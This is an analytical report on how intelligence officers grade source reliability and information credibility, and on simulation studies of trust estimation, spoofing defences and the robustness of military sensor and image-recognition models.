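These counts are weaker evidence against independence than they look. At least 74% of the reports were graded B and at least 74% were graded 2, so more than half would have been graded B2 even if officers had chosen the two grades separately. Good sources also send more true reports than bad ones, so honest grading should produce some correlation between the two grades.

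Samet tested the question more directly, with 37 Army captains finishing a military intelligence course. They completed the same forms twice, two weeks apart. In one task, a computer fault had supposedly deleted one of a report's two grades, and the captains estimated how likely each possible value of the missing grade was. Ten treated the remaining grade as uninformative. The other 27 expected the missing grade to match it; for example, they thought a C most likely went with a 3. Afterwards, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly judge the two grades independently.

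Samet's explanation is that when an officer knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best available guide to whether the report is true. This is hard to dispute and suggests that the fault lies at least partly with the rule rather than the officers.

### Whether graders agree

Baker and Mace ran a follow-up with officers on an intelligence course and compared their grades with the school's answers. Samet reports that the officers differed from the school about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% on credibility. A flow diagram of simple questions, meant to lead them to the right grade, did not improve their grading. The school's answers are not ground truth, but a credibility grade can't convey much if officers and instructors disagree on it about half the time.

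People who read the grades agree better than this, at least about their order. Samet's captains estimated the probability that a report was true for each of the 25 combinations of a letter from A to E and a number from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between two captains, which is 1 when they put the combinations in the same order, averaged 0.89. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions for giving some incoherent answers.

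The same person may also read a grade differently on different occasions. In 2023 David Mandel and colleagues, who study intelligence analysis, had analysts rate the same codes twice. Their answers seemed steadier when letter and digit matched, as in A1, than when they clashed, as in A5. Later researchers attributed much of this difference to the measure of error, which tended to be small whenever both answers were extreme, as answers for A1 usually are. In 2025 they tried another measure, and answers were steadiest for codes that matched only partly, such as A3. A reanalysis of the 2023 data gave the same pattern. But the new measure slightly penalises extreme answers, so it is still unclear whether clashing grades make readers less consistent.

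### What probabilities readers attach to the grades

Samet also showed the captains each grade by itself, in a report that their camp would be attacked the next day. These are the average probabilities they gave for the attack:

| Letter alone | Probability | Digit alone | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 1 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.73 | 2 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.57 | 3 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.36 | 4 | 0.38 |
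| E | 0.18 | 5 | 0.21 |

The average captain expected one report in seven from a "completely reliable" source to be false. Individual answers varied widely, from 0.40 to 0.80 for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true", and from 0.03 to 0.53 for "improbable". One officer could judge an "improbable" report almost certainly false while another judged it about as likely to be true as false. Icard cites a study by Johnson in which answers for "improbable" varied even more, from 0 to 0.70.

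When the captains saw both grades, they gave more weight to credibility (the digit) than to reliability (the letter). A one-step drop in credibility lowered their estimate about as much as a two-step drop in reliability. Their average estimate was 0.38 for A5 but about 0.75 for E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source. In another task, they had to choose which of two camps the enemy would attack, based on two reports. One report had the better letter and the other had the better digit. The captains followed the digit 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Icard describes a similar result from a study in which 55 officers rated 40 messages. Credibility accounted for 57% of the messages' judged quality and relevance for 19%.

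Newer experiments have mostly not found this dominance. In 2023, Mandel and colleagues found no sign that analysts weighted the two grades unequally when judging accuracy. In 2025, 74 Canadian and British analysts rated codes on scales from 0 to 100. They considered E1 somewhat more likely to be accurate than A5, but saw no clear difference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they favoured the code with the better source in all three pairs, so the wording of the question evidently matters. A second experiment, with 175 members of the public, found no clear difference in accuracy for any of the pairs. The 2025 participants saw codes without any context, while Samet's captains had a story about an attack, which may explain part of the difference in results.

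F and 6, which mean "cannot be judged", cause a separate problem. Icard reports that Mandel and colleagues found that people read A to C and 1 to 3 as favourable, D, E, 4 and 5 as unfavourable, and F and 6 as in between. Readers apparently treat the lack of any basis for judgment as a middling grade.

### Problems in the definitions

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The credibility scale mixes truth with corroboration. A true report with a single source cannot be rated better than 2, and the first warning of a surprise attack may be rated 5 because it contradicts everything else on file. Samet raises the opposite case, in which a few sources report the same highly improbable thing and their reports would qualify for a 1. Matching reports from three agents controlled by the enemy would also qualify for a 1 if the officer believed the agents were independent.

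The letter grade for a source's reliability is not specific to a subject. A shopkeeper graded B may be very good at counting drones and very bad at telling one type from another, but the B applies to both. The grade also combines authenticity, trustworthiness and competence, although an honest witness with poor eyesight needs to be handled differently from a dishonest one with good eyesight.

The definitions also lack numbers. C and D both describe a source that has provided valid information in the past, but C means there is "doubt" and D means there is "significant doubt". An officer cannot tell from the definitions whether a source with seven correct reports out of eight should get a B, or whether one with four out of eight should get a C or a D.

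### Proposed replacements

Samet wanted to replace both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything known about the source, the content and the situation. Staff would still keep each source's record, perhaps separately for different subjects, and use it to manage collection. In 1970, NATO analysts had argued for using numbers because numbers work across languages and computers can process them. Of Samet's captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 did not.

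Grading a report with a numerical probability removes the ambiguity about what the grader meant, but the grader may still be wrong. Samet expected it to be very hard to get officers to give well-calibrated probabilities. A single number is also harder to correct later if staff discard the reasons for it. When an informant turns out to work for the enemy, somebody has to regrade every report that relied on him.

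Others would keep the judgment and improve how people make it. Irwin and Mandel wrote a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves about a source and a report, and later suggested having several people grade the same item and combining their answers. This should reduce random disagreement, but not errors that all the graders share.

In the dynamic logic that Icard published in 2024, credibility is the main grade and reliability corrects it. An officer first grades the message's credibility from 1 to 6. The source's reliability grade, from A to F, then acts as an update rule that adjusts this value to give a single final score. Since people seem to use three levels rather than six, Icard also groups each scale into favourable, neutral and unfavourable, which leaves nine combinations.

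These nine match a classification of messages by content (true, false or indeterminate) and source (honest, dishonest or imprecise). For instance, a false report from an honest source is misinformation, and a true report from a source who meant to deceive is a "subjective lie". Icard ranks the nine from best to worst and reports that the scores from the logic give the same order.

The logic usefully fixes the order in which to apply the two grades, so two officers who start from the same letter and digit must reach the same score. Its empirical basis is weaker, because Icard puts credibility first on the basis of Samet's results and similar ones, which the newer experiments mostly fail to reproduce. The ranking is also odd for a method that puts credibility first, since it places an honest mistake above a true report from a liar. Icard's reason is that the liar intends to deceive, but a commander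 who needs to know where the drones went would prefer the true report.

### The case for a simple shared scale

These faults do not show that armed forces would do better without the code. SANS, a cybersecurity training company, explains that the Royal Navy wanted a uniform notation so that staff could compare reports on the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. That need remains, and a two-character code fits into any radio message. Samet's captains broadly agreed on which codes were better than others, and in 2025 both the analysts and the public gave higher ratings to better grades. This level of agreement may be enough when a person only has to decide which of twenty reports to read first.

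Not every replacement for the code would be safer. An entry of "0.73" looks like a measurement even if an officer guessed it. Samet called for testing any new system against the old one, in the laboratory and in the field, before adopting it, and the 2025 researchers were still recommending that the code be compared with its alternatives. The easiest improvement may be to keep the letter and also store the count it is based on, which for the shopkeeper is seven correct reports out of eight.

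### Grades as input to software

Fusion software has to turn a letter grade into a number, and this can go wrong in several ways. Suppose a programmer uses 0.73, the captains' average for B, as the reliability figure in discounting. The shopkeeper's flat statement that drones flew past then gets a belief of 0.73, with 0.27 left as ignorance. Splitting the ignorance equally between true and false gives a probability of 87%. But the captains' 0.73 was already the probability that such a report is true, so the conversion has added 14 points without any new evidence.

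Using the digit is riskier still, because it already reflects other reports. Suppose drones are as likely as not beforehand, and a radar detection is nine times as likely if they are there. The shopkeeper's call has odds of 2.7 to 1 on the letter alone, and the radar raises them to 24 to 1. But if the officer has upgraded the call to a 1 because of the radar, software that uses the captains' 0.93 starts from 13 to 1. It then counts the same radar detection again, multiplying the odds by nine to about 120 to 1. The operator expects one false alarm in about 120 when the true rate is one in 25. Designers can avoid this by giving the software only the letter whenever it also fuses the confirming reports.

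Grades F and 6 need to be handled separately from the other grades. A database that stores the digits as ordinary numbers will rank a report that nobody can judge (6) below one that other evidence contradicts (5). Assigning 0.5 to both F and 6 is little better, because it treats missing evidence as balanced evidence.

The studies described here tested only people, so they can't show how a language model, which receives the code as text, would weigh a B2 against a D1. Samet's design would be easy to repeat on a model. A tester could present the 25 combinations in random order, with and without the official definitions, and check whether the model's probabilities are in the right order and stay the same when the test is repeated. The tester should also check whether the model's summaries keep the codes. If a summary merges a B2 report and an E4 report into one sentence without them, the operator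 cannot tell which part came from the unreliable source.

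## Simulation tests of trust estimates between networked sensors

When drones exchange lists of vehicles ten times a second, no officer can grade each drone as a source. Software has to estimate each drone's reliability from the reports, mostly by checking whether drones viewing the same ground report the same objects.

Ordinary network security does not detect false reports from a drone that an enemy has hacked or captured, because the drone still has valid cryptographic keys and its reports arrive correctly signed. Some older methods for faulty computer networks exclude any member that departs from the consensus. Those methods would also exclude uncompromised drones, because their cameras sometimes miss vehicles or report vehicles that are not there.

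*Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a trust estimation method for surveillance drones. The research offices of the US Navy and Air Force partly funded the work. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (multi-agent trust estimator), also by Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), applies nearly the same method to cars and roadside sensors at city intersections. The researchers tested both versions only in simulation, where they knew which network members were under attack and could score every trust estimate against the truth.

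### From overlapping views to a trust figure

The method keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each network member and each track. Trust in a member corresponds roughly to source reliability, and trust in a track to information credibility. Under NATO doctrine, officers should judge these two independently, but this method is designed to calculate each from the other. A member gains trust by reporting tracks that already have high trust, and a track gains trust when trusted members report it.

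To compare members fairly, the software has to predict what each should have seen. For a drone with a camera pointing straight down, this requires only the drone's position and the camera's properties. The camera sees out to an angle of arctan(n/2f) on each side, where n is the image width and f is the focal length, both in pixels. With a width of 1,920 and a focal length of 960, the angle is 45 degrees, so a drone at 100 metres covers 100 metres of ground on each side.

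The visible area of a street-level sensor is harder to predict because buses and buildings block its view. MATE works out this area from the sensor's own laser scan, taking the farthest return in each direction as the limit of the view.

The software then matches the member's tracks with the network's fused tracks. It turns each match or mismatch into what Hallyburton and Pajic call a pseudomeasurement, as if the network had an instrument for measuring trust. Each one has a value, from 0 for distrust to 1 for trust, and a confidence, also from 0 to 1. MATE uses these rules:

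| Situation | Pseudomeasurement for the track | Pseudomeasurement for the member |
|---|---|---|
| The member reports the object | Value 1; confidence equals trust in the member | Value equals trust in the track; confidence is 1 minus the variance of that trust |
| The object should be in view, but the member does not report it | Value 0; confidence equals trust in the member | Value is 1 minus trust in the track; confidence as above |
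| The object is outside the member's view | None | None |

A car therefore loses no trust for missing a pedestrian behind a bus. A member also loses little trust for failing to report a track that is probably false. If trust in the track is 0.1, a member that does not report it receives a value of 0.9.

A Beta distribution stores the evidence. It describes what is known about a quantity between 0 and 1 with two numbers, α and β, which act here as running counts of agreements and contradictions. The expected trust is α/(α + β). Each update adds the new pseudomeasurements:

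α_new = α_old + sum of (c × v)

β_new = β_old + sum of (w × c × (1 − v))

In this update, v is the value, c is the confidence and w is an extra weight on contradictions. In the plain version, w is 1. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that trust should take a lot of consistent data to build and only a little inconsistent data to lose, so they raise w when v falls below a threshold. Without the threshold, the extra weight would also penalize near-agreement. With w = 9, for example, a value of 0.9 would add as much to β as to α.

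MATE can also let old evidence fade by moving α and β part of the way back to their starting values between updates. A member that nobody has been able to check therefore gradually loses its reputation, good or bad. Fading partly protects against an attacker who behaves well at first, like the informant who gives eight true reports before he lies. Without it, one minute of agreement about a single object, at ten updates a second and a confidence of 0.9, would add 540 to α, and a handful of contradictions would then hardly change the trust estimate.

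### A worked example

Suppose a drone starts at Beta(8, 2), an expected trust of 0.80, and then contradicts the rest of the network five times in a row. For simplicity, let each contradiction have a value of 0 and a confidence of 0.9. In the plain version, β grows by 4.5, from 2 to 6.5, and trust falls to 8/14.5 = 0.55. If each contradiction counts three times as much, β grows by 13.5, from 2 to 15.5, and trust falls to 8/23.5 = 0.34.

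At ten updates a second, this takes half a second. Recovery is slower. To return to 0.80, the drone needs 20 full agreements at the same confidence in the plain version, and 60 if each contradiction counts three times.

The drone paper fuses positions with covariance intersection. It gives each member a weight equal to its expected trust divided by the sum of all members' expected trust, instead of choosing the weights that minimise the fused uncertainty.

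Suppose this drone and two others, each with a trust of 0.9, report the position of the same truck with equal covariances. The other two are right, and the distrusted drone is wrong by 100 metres:

| Weighting | Weight of the bad report | Error in the fused position |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 33 m |
| Trust of 0.80, before the contradictions | 0.31 | 31 m |
| Trust of 0.55, plain update | 0.23 | 23 m |
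| Trust of 0.34, contradictions count three times | 0.16 | 16 m |

Weighting by trust only halves the error. After 26 contradictions at the triple weight, the drone's trust would be 0.10 and the error about 5 metres. The network has to exclude the drone to eliminate the error.

False precision is still a problem, as it is with ordinary covariance intersection. If the bad drone reports an error of 5 metres and the other two each report 20 metres, its information counts 16 times as much as that from either of the others. The fused position is then wrong by 75 metres, even with the bad drone's trust at 0.34.

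The fused covariance does not reflect disagreement between the drones either. If all three report an error of 20 metres, the stated error of the fused result is also 20 metres, however far apart their estimates are. Hallyburton and Pajic add a separate figure, which they call fusion confidence. It is a weighted average of the variances of the trust distributions, so a higher value means less confidence, because the result depends more on members whose trust is still uncertain.

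MATE instead uses trust to scale how much each report changes a track. When a member's report arrives, the tracking software normally corrects the track by some fraction of the difference between the two. MATE multiplies that fraction by the member's trust raised to an adjustable power. It also flags any track whose own trust is too low. The software keeps flagged tracks internally because they are still evidence about the members that reported them.

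### Surveillance drones and city intersections

For the drone tests, Hallyburton and Pajic adapted CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars. They placed 50 drones on fixed routes over a simulated city, each with a downward-facing camera that took ten pictures a second. The drones exchanged positions and tracks instead of pictures, which required just under 35 kilobits a second per drone, compared with nearly 500 megabits for uncompressed high-definition video. The low data rate suits a military radio network, but a drone can compare only what others conclude from their pictures.

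In the main test, 25 drones flew normally for 1.5 seconds before an attacker made some of them report vehicles that did not exist. Precision, the share of reported objects that are real, fell at first whether or not the network estimated trust. With trust estimates, it then returned to about its earlier level. The early drop occurs because the trust estimates can adjust only after some contradictions appear, and a system that proposes targets could act on a false vehicle in that time.

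Hallyburton and Pajic varied the number of drones from 10 to 50 and found that trust estimates became much more accurate as the network became denser, both without attacks and with attacks on up to half of the drones. In one layout with ten drones, one drone's view overlapped with no other, so the network could not check its reports, while another's overlapped with four, so the network could judge it with some confidence. If an attacker invents a vehicle in an area that only one drone can see, comparing the drones' reports will not expose it. Performance also fell as the share of attacked drones rose, though the network still did better with trust estimates than without them.

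The intersection tests used four members, a mix of cars and roadside sensors, which sent their tracks to a central computer. Hallyburton and Pajic tuned the method on hundreds of randomised attacks and then kept the settings fixed for three case studies.

In one case, an attacker added stationary false objects to one member's reports. MATE removed 94% of the extra tracking error that the attack caused, measured as wrong positions plus penalties for missing and false objects. In another case, the attacker controlled two of the four members and the false objects moved around, and MATE removed 76% of the extra error. In the remaining case, one member stopped reporting two real objects. The fused picture barely changed because the other members still detected them, but trust in that member fell quickly. This early warning may be the most useful result for a commander, since the network could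 distrust the member before its omissions did any damage.

The paper also reports that MATE detects compromised members with nearly 90% accuracy. This accuracy, 87% and 92% in the first case, measures how close the trust estimates are to the ideal, not the share of attackers detected. A compromised member with an expected trust of 0.1 scores 90%, and so does an honest one with 0.9. Only one of the four members was under attack, so the case cannot be used to estimate what share of attackers the method would detect. The corresponding score for the drones was near 80%.

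### Radar, ship transponders and cameras at sea

Drones with the same type of camera can agree and still be wrong. If an enemy sets out an inflatable launcher, the drones will all report it as real and gain trust. Comparing different types of sensor makes this deception harder, because the decoy also has to produce the right radar return or heat.

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tried this with data that an uncrewed vessel recorded off Plymouth, England, between 2022 and 2024. They compared camera images, radar and AIS, which ships use to broadcast their identity, position and size. AIS has no built-in authentication, so false messages are easy to send.

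The system runs a separate detection model on each input, then checks whether the other inputs show the same contact, whether the positions agree, and whether properties such as size match. The size check is meant to catch cases like an attacker broadcasting the AIS signal of an oil tanker from beside a buoy. The buoy gives a radar contact in the right place, but a much smaller one than a tanker would.

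Each check adds a fixed amount to the detection model's confidence if the contact passes and subtracts it if the contact fails, within limits of 0 and 1. Suppose the amount is 0.3 for each of the three checks. A false tanker with a confidence of 0.75 that fails all three drops to 0, and a faint contact with a confidence of 0.1 that passes all three rises to 1. The score is therefore not a calibrated probability, and an operator should not read 1 as certainty.

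Walter and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth, so lower figures are better:

| Test | Detection models alone | With cross-checks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | 29% |
| Altered pixels that create false radar and AIS contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 | 35% |
| Patch that creates a false camera contact | 0.25 | 0.00 | 100% |
| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | 100% |
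| Three spoofed contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | 20% |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | 29% |

The reductions of up to 35%, 100% and 100% in the paper's summary are the best case for each type of attack. Walter and colleagues explain that the system should do better with more contacts because it has more to compare. The change from three contacts to five fits this, but the change from one to three goes strongly the other way, possibly because some of the false AIS and radar contacts happened to line up and passed the checks together.

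Simple JPEG compression protected against altered pixels better than the cross-checks did, with a score of 0.20. Walter and colleagues object that compression can erase small, distant boats, and it does nothing about spoofed AIS messages. They suggest that designers could combine the two defences.

The system probably scored perfectly against the patch because it dismisses any boat without a matching radar or AIS contact, and the false boat had neither. A real vessel that has switched off its AIS and reflects little radar would look much the same. The paper mentions stealth ships as an exception, but such vessels may matter most in a war at sea.

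### Attackers who falsify a single object

Hiding one launcher may be enough for an attacker, and the compromised drone can report everything else correctly. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this defeats methods like MATE. For example, a drone might report 20 objects correctly and one wrongly in every update. If all the confidences are equal and contradictions count three times as much as confirmations, its trust settles at 20/(20 + 3) = 0.87. Watching for longer does not help, because correct reports accumulate along with the wrong ones.

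Invented objects are a particular problem because the attacker's own report counts as evidence for them. Suppose a new track starts at Beta(1, 1) and contradictions get no extra weight. A compromised drone with a trust of 0.8 reports the object, and two honest drones with a trust of 0.9 should see it but do not. The update gives Beta(1.8, 2.8), a trust of 0.39. Under MATE's rules, the compromised drone then receives a value of 0.39 and each honest drone 0.61. This difference is small, and repeating the same reports widens it only to about 0.31 against 0.69.

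Liu and colleagues therefore built SABER, which runs MATE for overall trust and examines suspicious cases more closely. For each pair of a member and an object, SABER keeps a running score that rises when the member omits the object or reports it without support, and falls otherwise. Suppose honest members miss an object 10% of the time and SABER looks for a miss rate of 50%. Each miss then adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the score, and each correct report subtracts 0.59, but the score cannot fall below 0. Correct reports soon offset an occasional miss, but repeated misses push the score over the limit.

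Once that happens, the pair gets its own Beta distribution. SABER checks the report against the other members only, ignoring everything the suspected member has reported about the object. The member's overall trust cannot exceed that of its least trusted pair, so 20 correct reports no longer offset one persistent falsehood.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a public set of simulated driving scenes with three to five vehicles, one of them under an attacker's control for ten frames. These are the results when the vehicles exchanged lists of objects and the attacker falsified just one:

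| Attack | Method | Attackers flagged | Honest vehicles flagged during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real object | MATE | 97% | 15% |
| Hiding a real object | SABER | 90% | 3% |
| Inventing an object | MATE | 11% | 10% |
| Inventing an object | SABER | 100% | 6% |

MATE flagged the inventors hardly more often than honest vehicles. Before any attack, it had already flagged between 22% and 28% of honest vehicles, depending on the test, while SABER had flagged less than 2%. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and colleagues chose, but SABER also did better on a measure that uses no threshold. For a randomly chosen inventor and honest vehicle, MATE gave the inventor the lower trust 53% of the time, slightly better than chance, while SABER did so 96% of the time.

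Quadrupling MATE's penalty for contradictions did not make it perform well. It caught 36% of the vehicles that invented objects but also flagged 32% of honest vehicles. SABER had to exclude the suspect's own reports to work. When Liu and colleagues included those reports and kept the same threshold, SABER's detection of invented objects fell from 100% to zero.

SABER may miss an attack that lasts only one or two frames, or an attacker who switches from one object to another before the evidence builds up. When vehicles exchanged object lists, it detected invented objects much more often in attacks lasting ten frames than in those lasting seven. Liu and colleagues also exclude attackers who hide an object by falsely declaring that it was outside their view. This looks like a serious omission, because a compromised drone that reports a blocked camera leaves no contradiction to count.

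### Sparse views and attackers who support each other

Attackers can also coordinate to report the same false object. In the example with two honest drones, a second compromised drone with a trust of 0.8 would raise trust in the false track from 0.39 to 0.48. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers are harder to identify unless some of the members that contradict them have high trust. Trust in a false track also rises without collusion if too few honest members are looking. With one honest drone instead of two, trust in the single attacker's false track rises to 0.49.

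Wang, Hsu, Pajic and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* with a method called NeST-Bayes. The software builds a graph of robots and objects with four kinds of link: a robot saw an object in its view, a robot missed an object in its view, two robots agreed about an object, or two robots contradicted each other about one. A neural network trained on simulated examples combines these links, including indirect ones, into a score s between 0 and 1 for each robot and object. The method then adds s to α and 1 − s to β. It needs no starting information about the robots, so each starts at Beta(1, 1).

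Wang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated scenarios with 5 to 20 robots. The attackers drew on a common set of false objects, so they could back each other up. In the table, precision is the share of trusted robots that are honest, and recall is the share of honest robots that the method trusts:

| Attackers | Trust everyone (precision / recall) | MATE | NeST-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.3% / 100% | 95.0% / 84.4% | 98.6% / 95.8% |
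| Cautious | 85.1% / 100% | 83.8% / 83.3% | 86.5% / 92.5% |
| 40–50% of all robots | 62.1% / 100% | 58.9% / 59.0% | 89.1% / 85.9% |

The cautious attackers checked what their neighbours had just reported, then invented only objects that others already seemed to support and hid only those that others had not confirmed. This left few contradictions, and no method could identify the attackers much better than trusting everyone would. Still, NeST-Bayes raised the share of accepted objects that were real from 88% to 97%, and MATE raised it to 96%. A network may therefore be able to keep most false objects off the map without identifying the attackers.

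Wang and colleagues also simulated a warehouse in which shelves often blocked the view and attackers controlled two of five robots. NeST-Bayes, without retraining, kept 85% of the real objects, and 97% of the objects it accepted were real. MATE kept 38% of the real objects, and its precision was 67%, lower than the 71% achieved by accepting every object. The averages count a run as zero when a method trusted no robot at all, which lowers MATE's precision. That penalty is fair, though, because a system that distrusts every robot gives its operator no usable information about the scene.

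Both retests of MATE were run by researchers promoting a newer method, who had a reason to choose conditions that favored the newer one. Still, the two teams found the same weakness, and one included MATE's co-inventor. MATE's original results seem to hold for attackers who make many uncoordinated changes in front of several witnesses, but they should not be taken as evidence about more careful attackers.

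### Honest errors and conditions outside the simulator

All of these methods treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability, but sometimes only the sensor that disagrees is right. Suppose a drone with a thermal camera detects a tank under a net, while two drones with ordinary cameras fly over the same spot and report nothing. A field-of-view calculation that ignores the net predicts that all three should see the tank, so the thermal drone loses trust each time it correctly reports it. The Admiralty code has a similar fault when it leads an officer to rate the first warning of a surprise attack 5, but the officer can at least ask what kind of camera the drone has.

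SABER tries to separate ordinary sensor errors from attacks by assuming that ordinary errors are mostly brief and far from the sensor. That was true in the simulated driving scenes, where most false or missing boxes were more than 50 metres away. It may be less true when the cause is a dirty lens, a damaged camera or smoke, which can spoil every image for minutes. Reducing trust is still reasonable in these cases because the affected data should get less weight in fusion, but it would be a mistake to conclude that an enemy controls the drone.

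The simulated networks also communicated more reliably than a jammed network would. The drone paper leaves out delays and lost messages on the grounds that buffers can handle them. But if a buffered message arrives two seconds late, a truck travelling at 15 metres per second will have moved 30 metres. The sensor may then appear to have missed the truck at its current position and reported a nonexistent one at its old position.

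Position data are another weak point. Wang and colleagues assume that robots report their own positions truthfully, and Hallyburton and Pajic left false field-of-view data to future work. If an enemy spoofs an honest drone's satellite navigation, the drone will report every vehicle in the wrong place and look like an attacker.

The software also cannot check the commander's choice of starting values. A commander can give a well-guarded drone high initial trust so that it outweighs several unknown ones, which can protect the network even when attackers are in the majority. But the drone paper warns that wrong starting values can seriously weaken detection, especially in a sparse network. A drone that starts at Beta(80, 20) has a trust of 0.80, the same as the drone in the worked example. After the same five contradictions at triple weight, its trust is still 0.70 instead of 0.34, which helps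 the enemy if they have captured it.

Only the maritime study used data from real sensors, and Walter and colleagues added the attacks to that data afterwards. The other tests ran entirely in simulators, with tactics programmed in advance. An opponent who knows the update rule can look for the behaviour it penalises least, as the cautious attackers did.

None of these studies included a human operator. The maritime system is meant to show its score to someone in a remote control room, keep suspicious contacts on the screen, and put green boxes around confirmed contacts. Walter and colleagues did not test whether operators would notice a low score or relax too much when they saw a green box.

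The alarms could also tire operators. If the rates for attacks that hide a single object stayed the same as in the driving scenes, then in a network of 20 members with one compromised, MATE would flag nearly three honest members along with the attacker, so about one alarm in four would be right. With SABER, nearly three in five alarms would be right, and the operator would still have to decide which drones to ignore.

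## Laboratory tests of models given missing, degraded or unfamiliar data

The trust methods for drone networks start from lists of detected objects, so they depend on the model that turns each picture into a list. To test such a model by itself, researchers can measure its accuracy, change the data in one known way and measure again.

Models that only have to name the object in a picture are usually measured by accuracy, the share of pictures they label correctly. Models that also have to find objects and draw boxes around them get a score called mean average precision (mAP). It runs from 0 to 100, but it is not the percentage of objects found. The score falls when the model misses or mislabels objects, draws boxes in the wrong place, or reports objects that aren't there. The lenient version, mAP50, accepts a box that roughly matches the true one, while the strict version averages the scores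 from ten increasingly demanding standards for that match.

### Radar models that recognise the background

Synthetic aperture radar builds images of the ground from radar echoes collected along an aircraft's path, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition in these images mainly on MSTAR, a public dataset of ten types of military vehicle. In the standard test, networks train on images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal, and they now identify the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees with about 99% accuracy.

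Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Evidently the ground around each type of vehicle looks recognisably different. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes that the scenes are all flat grassland, but that the height, density and water content of the vegetation can affect the radar echo. Details of how the images were collected might explain the pattern, but they are not public.

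This result shows that the background is enough to identify most vehicles, but not that an ordinary network uses it. A network could in principle ignore the background, since pictures of the vehicle alone gave 98.5% accuracy. An older experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, tested this more directly. They removed the background from pictures shown to a network trained on whole pictures, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Part of that fall may have occurred because the network had not been trained on pictures with the background removed.

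A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a factory area, a town and woodland. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 2.5%.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
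| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network did 8 points better without the background, so the background was misleading it. But it still lost 64 points when given only the vehicle, so the background explains only a small part of the drop. The "vehicle only" pictures also still contained some ground, because the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box was 45.

SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar pictures, could still often identify a vehicle that had been blanked out of the picture. It scored 79.2% on these altered MSTAR pictures, against 73.3% for a network pretrained on photographs. Both scored 99.1% on whole pictures, so a buyer who compared only these standard scores would see no difference between them.

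### Gaps in the reference library

An air force cannot photograph every vehicle from every angle. Shaya tested how this affects accuracy on ATRNet-STAR, which has pictures from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees below the horizontal. Each network was trained on 230 pictures per vehicle. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. On average, accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Dividing the 230 pictures among more angles did not help, though it might if each angle had many more pictures.

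When pictures from a given angle were missing for some vehicles, the network recognised those vehicles less accurately if it had been trained on pictures of other vehicles from that angle. In one test, it had to recognise vehicles at 60 degrees, but the closest angle in its training pictures was 15 degrees. It got 22.4% right. Shaya then added pictures at 60 degrees for 30 of the 40 vehicles, and accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%. In nearly all the errors, the network mistook the vehicle for one of the 30. It had apparently learned to identify any picture from 60 degrees as a vehicle it had already seen at that angle.

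An operator would probably not notice the errors, because the network correctly named the 30 vehicles it had data for at that angle 69% of the time. In a war, the vehicles with gaps in their data are likely to include the enemy's newest ones. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but reports only counts of the names the network gave, not its confidence scores.

### Few examples, camouflage and weather

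In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle in photographs taken from the ground. The detector had already learned from large collections of everyday pictures, but they had only 24 training pictures of each vehicle type. Its strict mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on ordinary vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were close and still clearly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

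Stein and colleagues had very few pictures of camouflaged vehicles, so they used an image generator to add camouflage to their training pictures. For comparison, they also drew black bars across the training pictures.

| Extra training pictures | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
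| Generated camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

The generator produced believable branches and nets but not believable multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering. The detector's score on real multi-spectral camouflage then fell slightly, though by no more than scores vary between training runs. After the researchers adapted the generator using 14 pairs of pictures, the score rose to between 76 and 80. Synthetic data can thus fill a gap in the training data if there are at least a few real examples to copy.

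Rain and snow can reduce a model's accuracy more than an obstacle that hides the same amount of the picture. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested models that learned from captioned internet pictures and can name a vehicle without any military-specific training. Given clear pictures of 18 types of vehicle, one model identified 81% correctly. When wide vertical bars covered about 80% of each picture but left some parts of the vehicle whole, accuracy dropped by about 22 percentage points. Thin simulated rain streaks covering the same area broke up every part of the vehicle, and accuracy dropped by 60 points.

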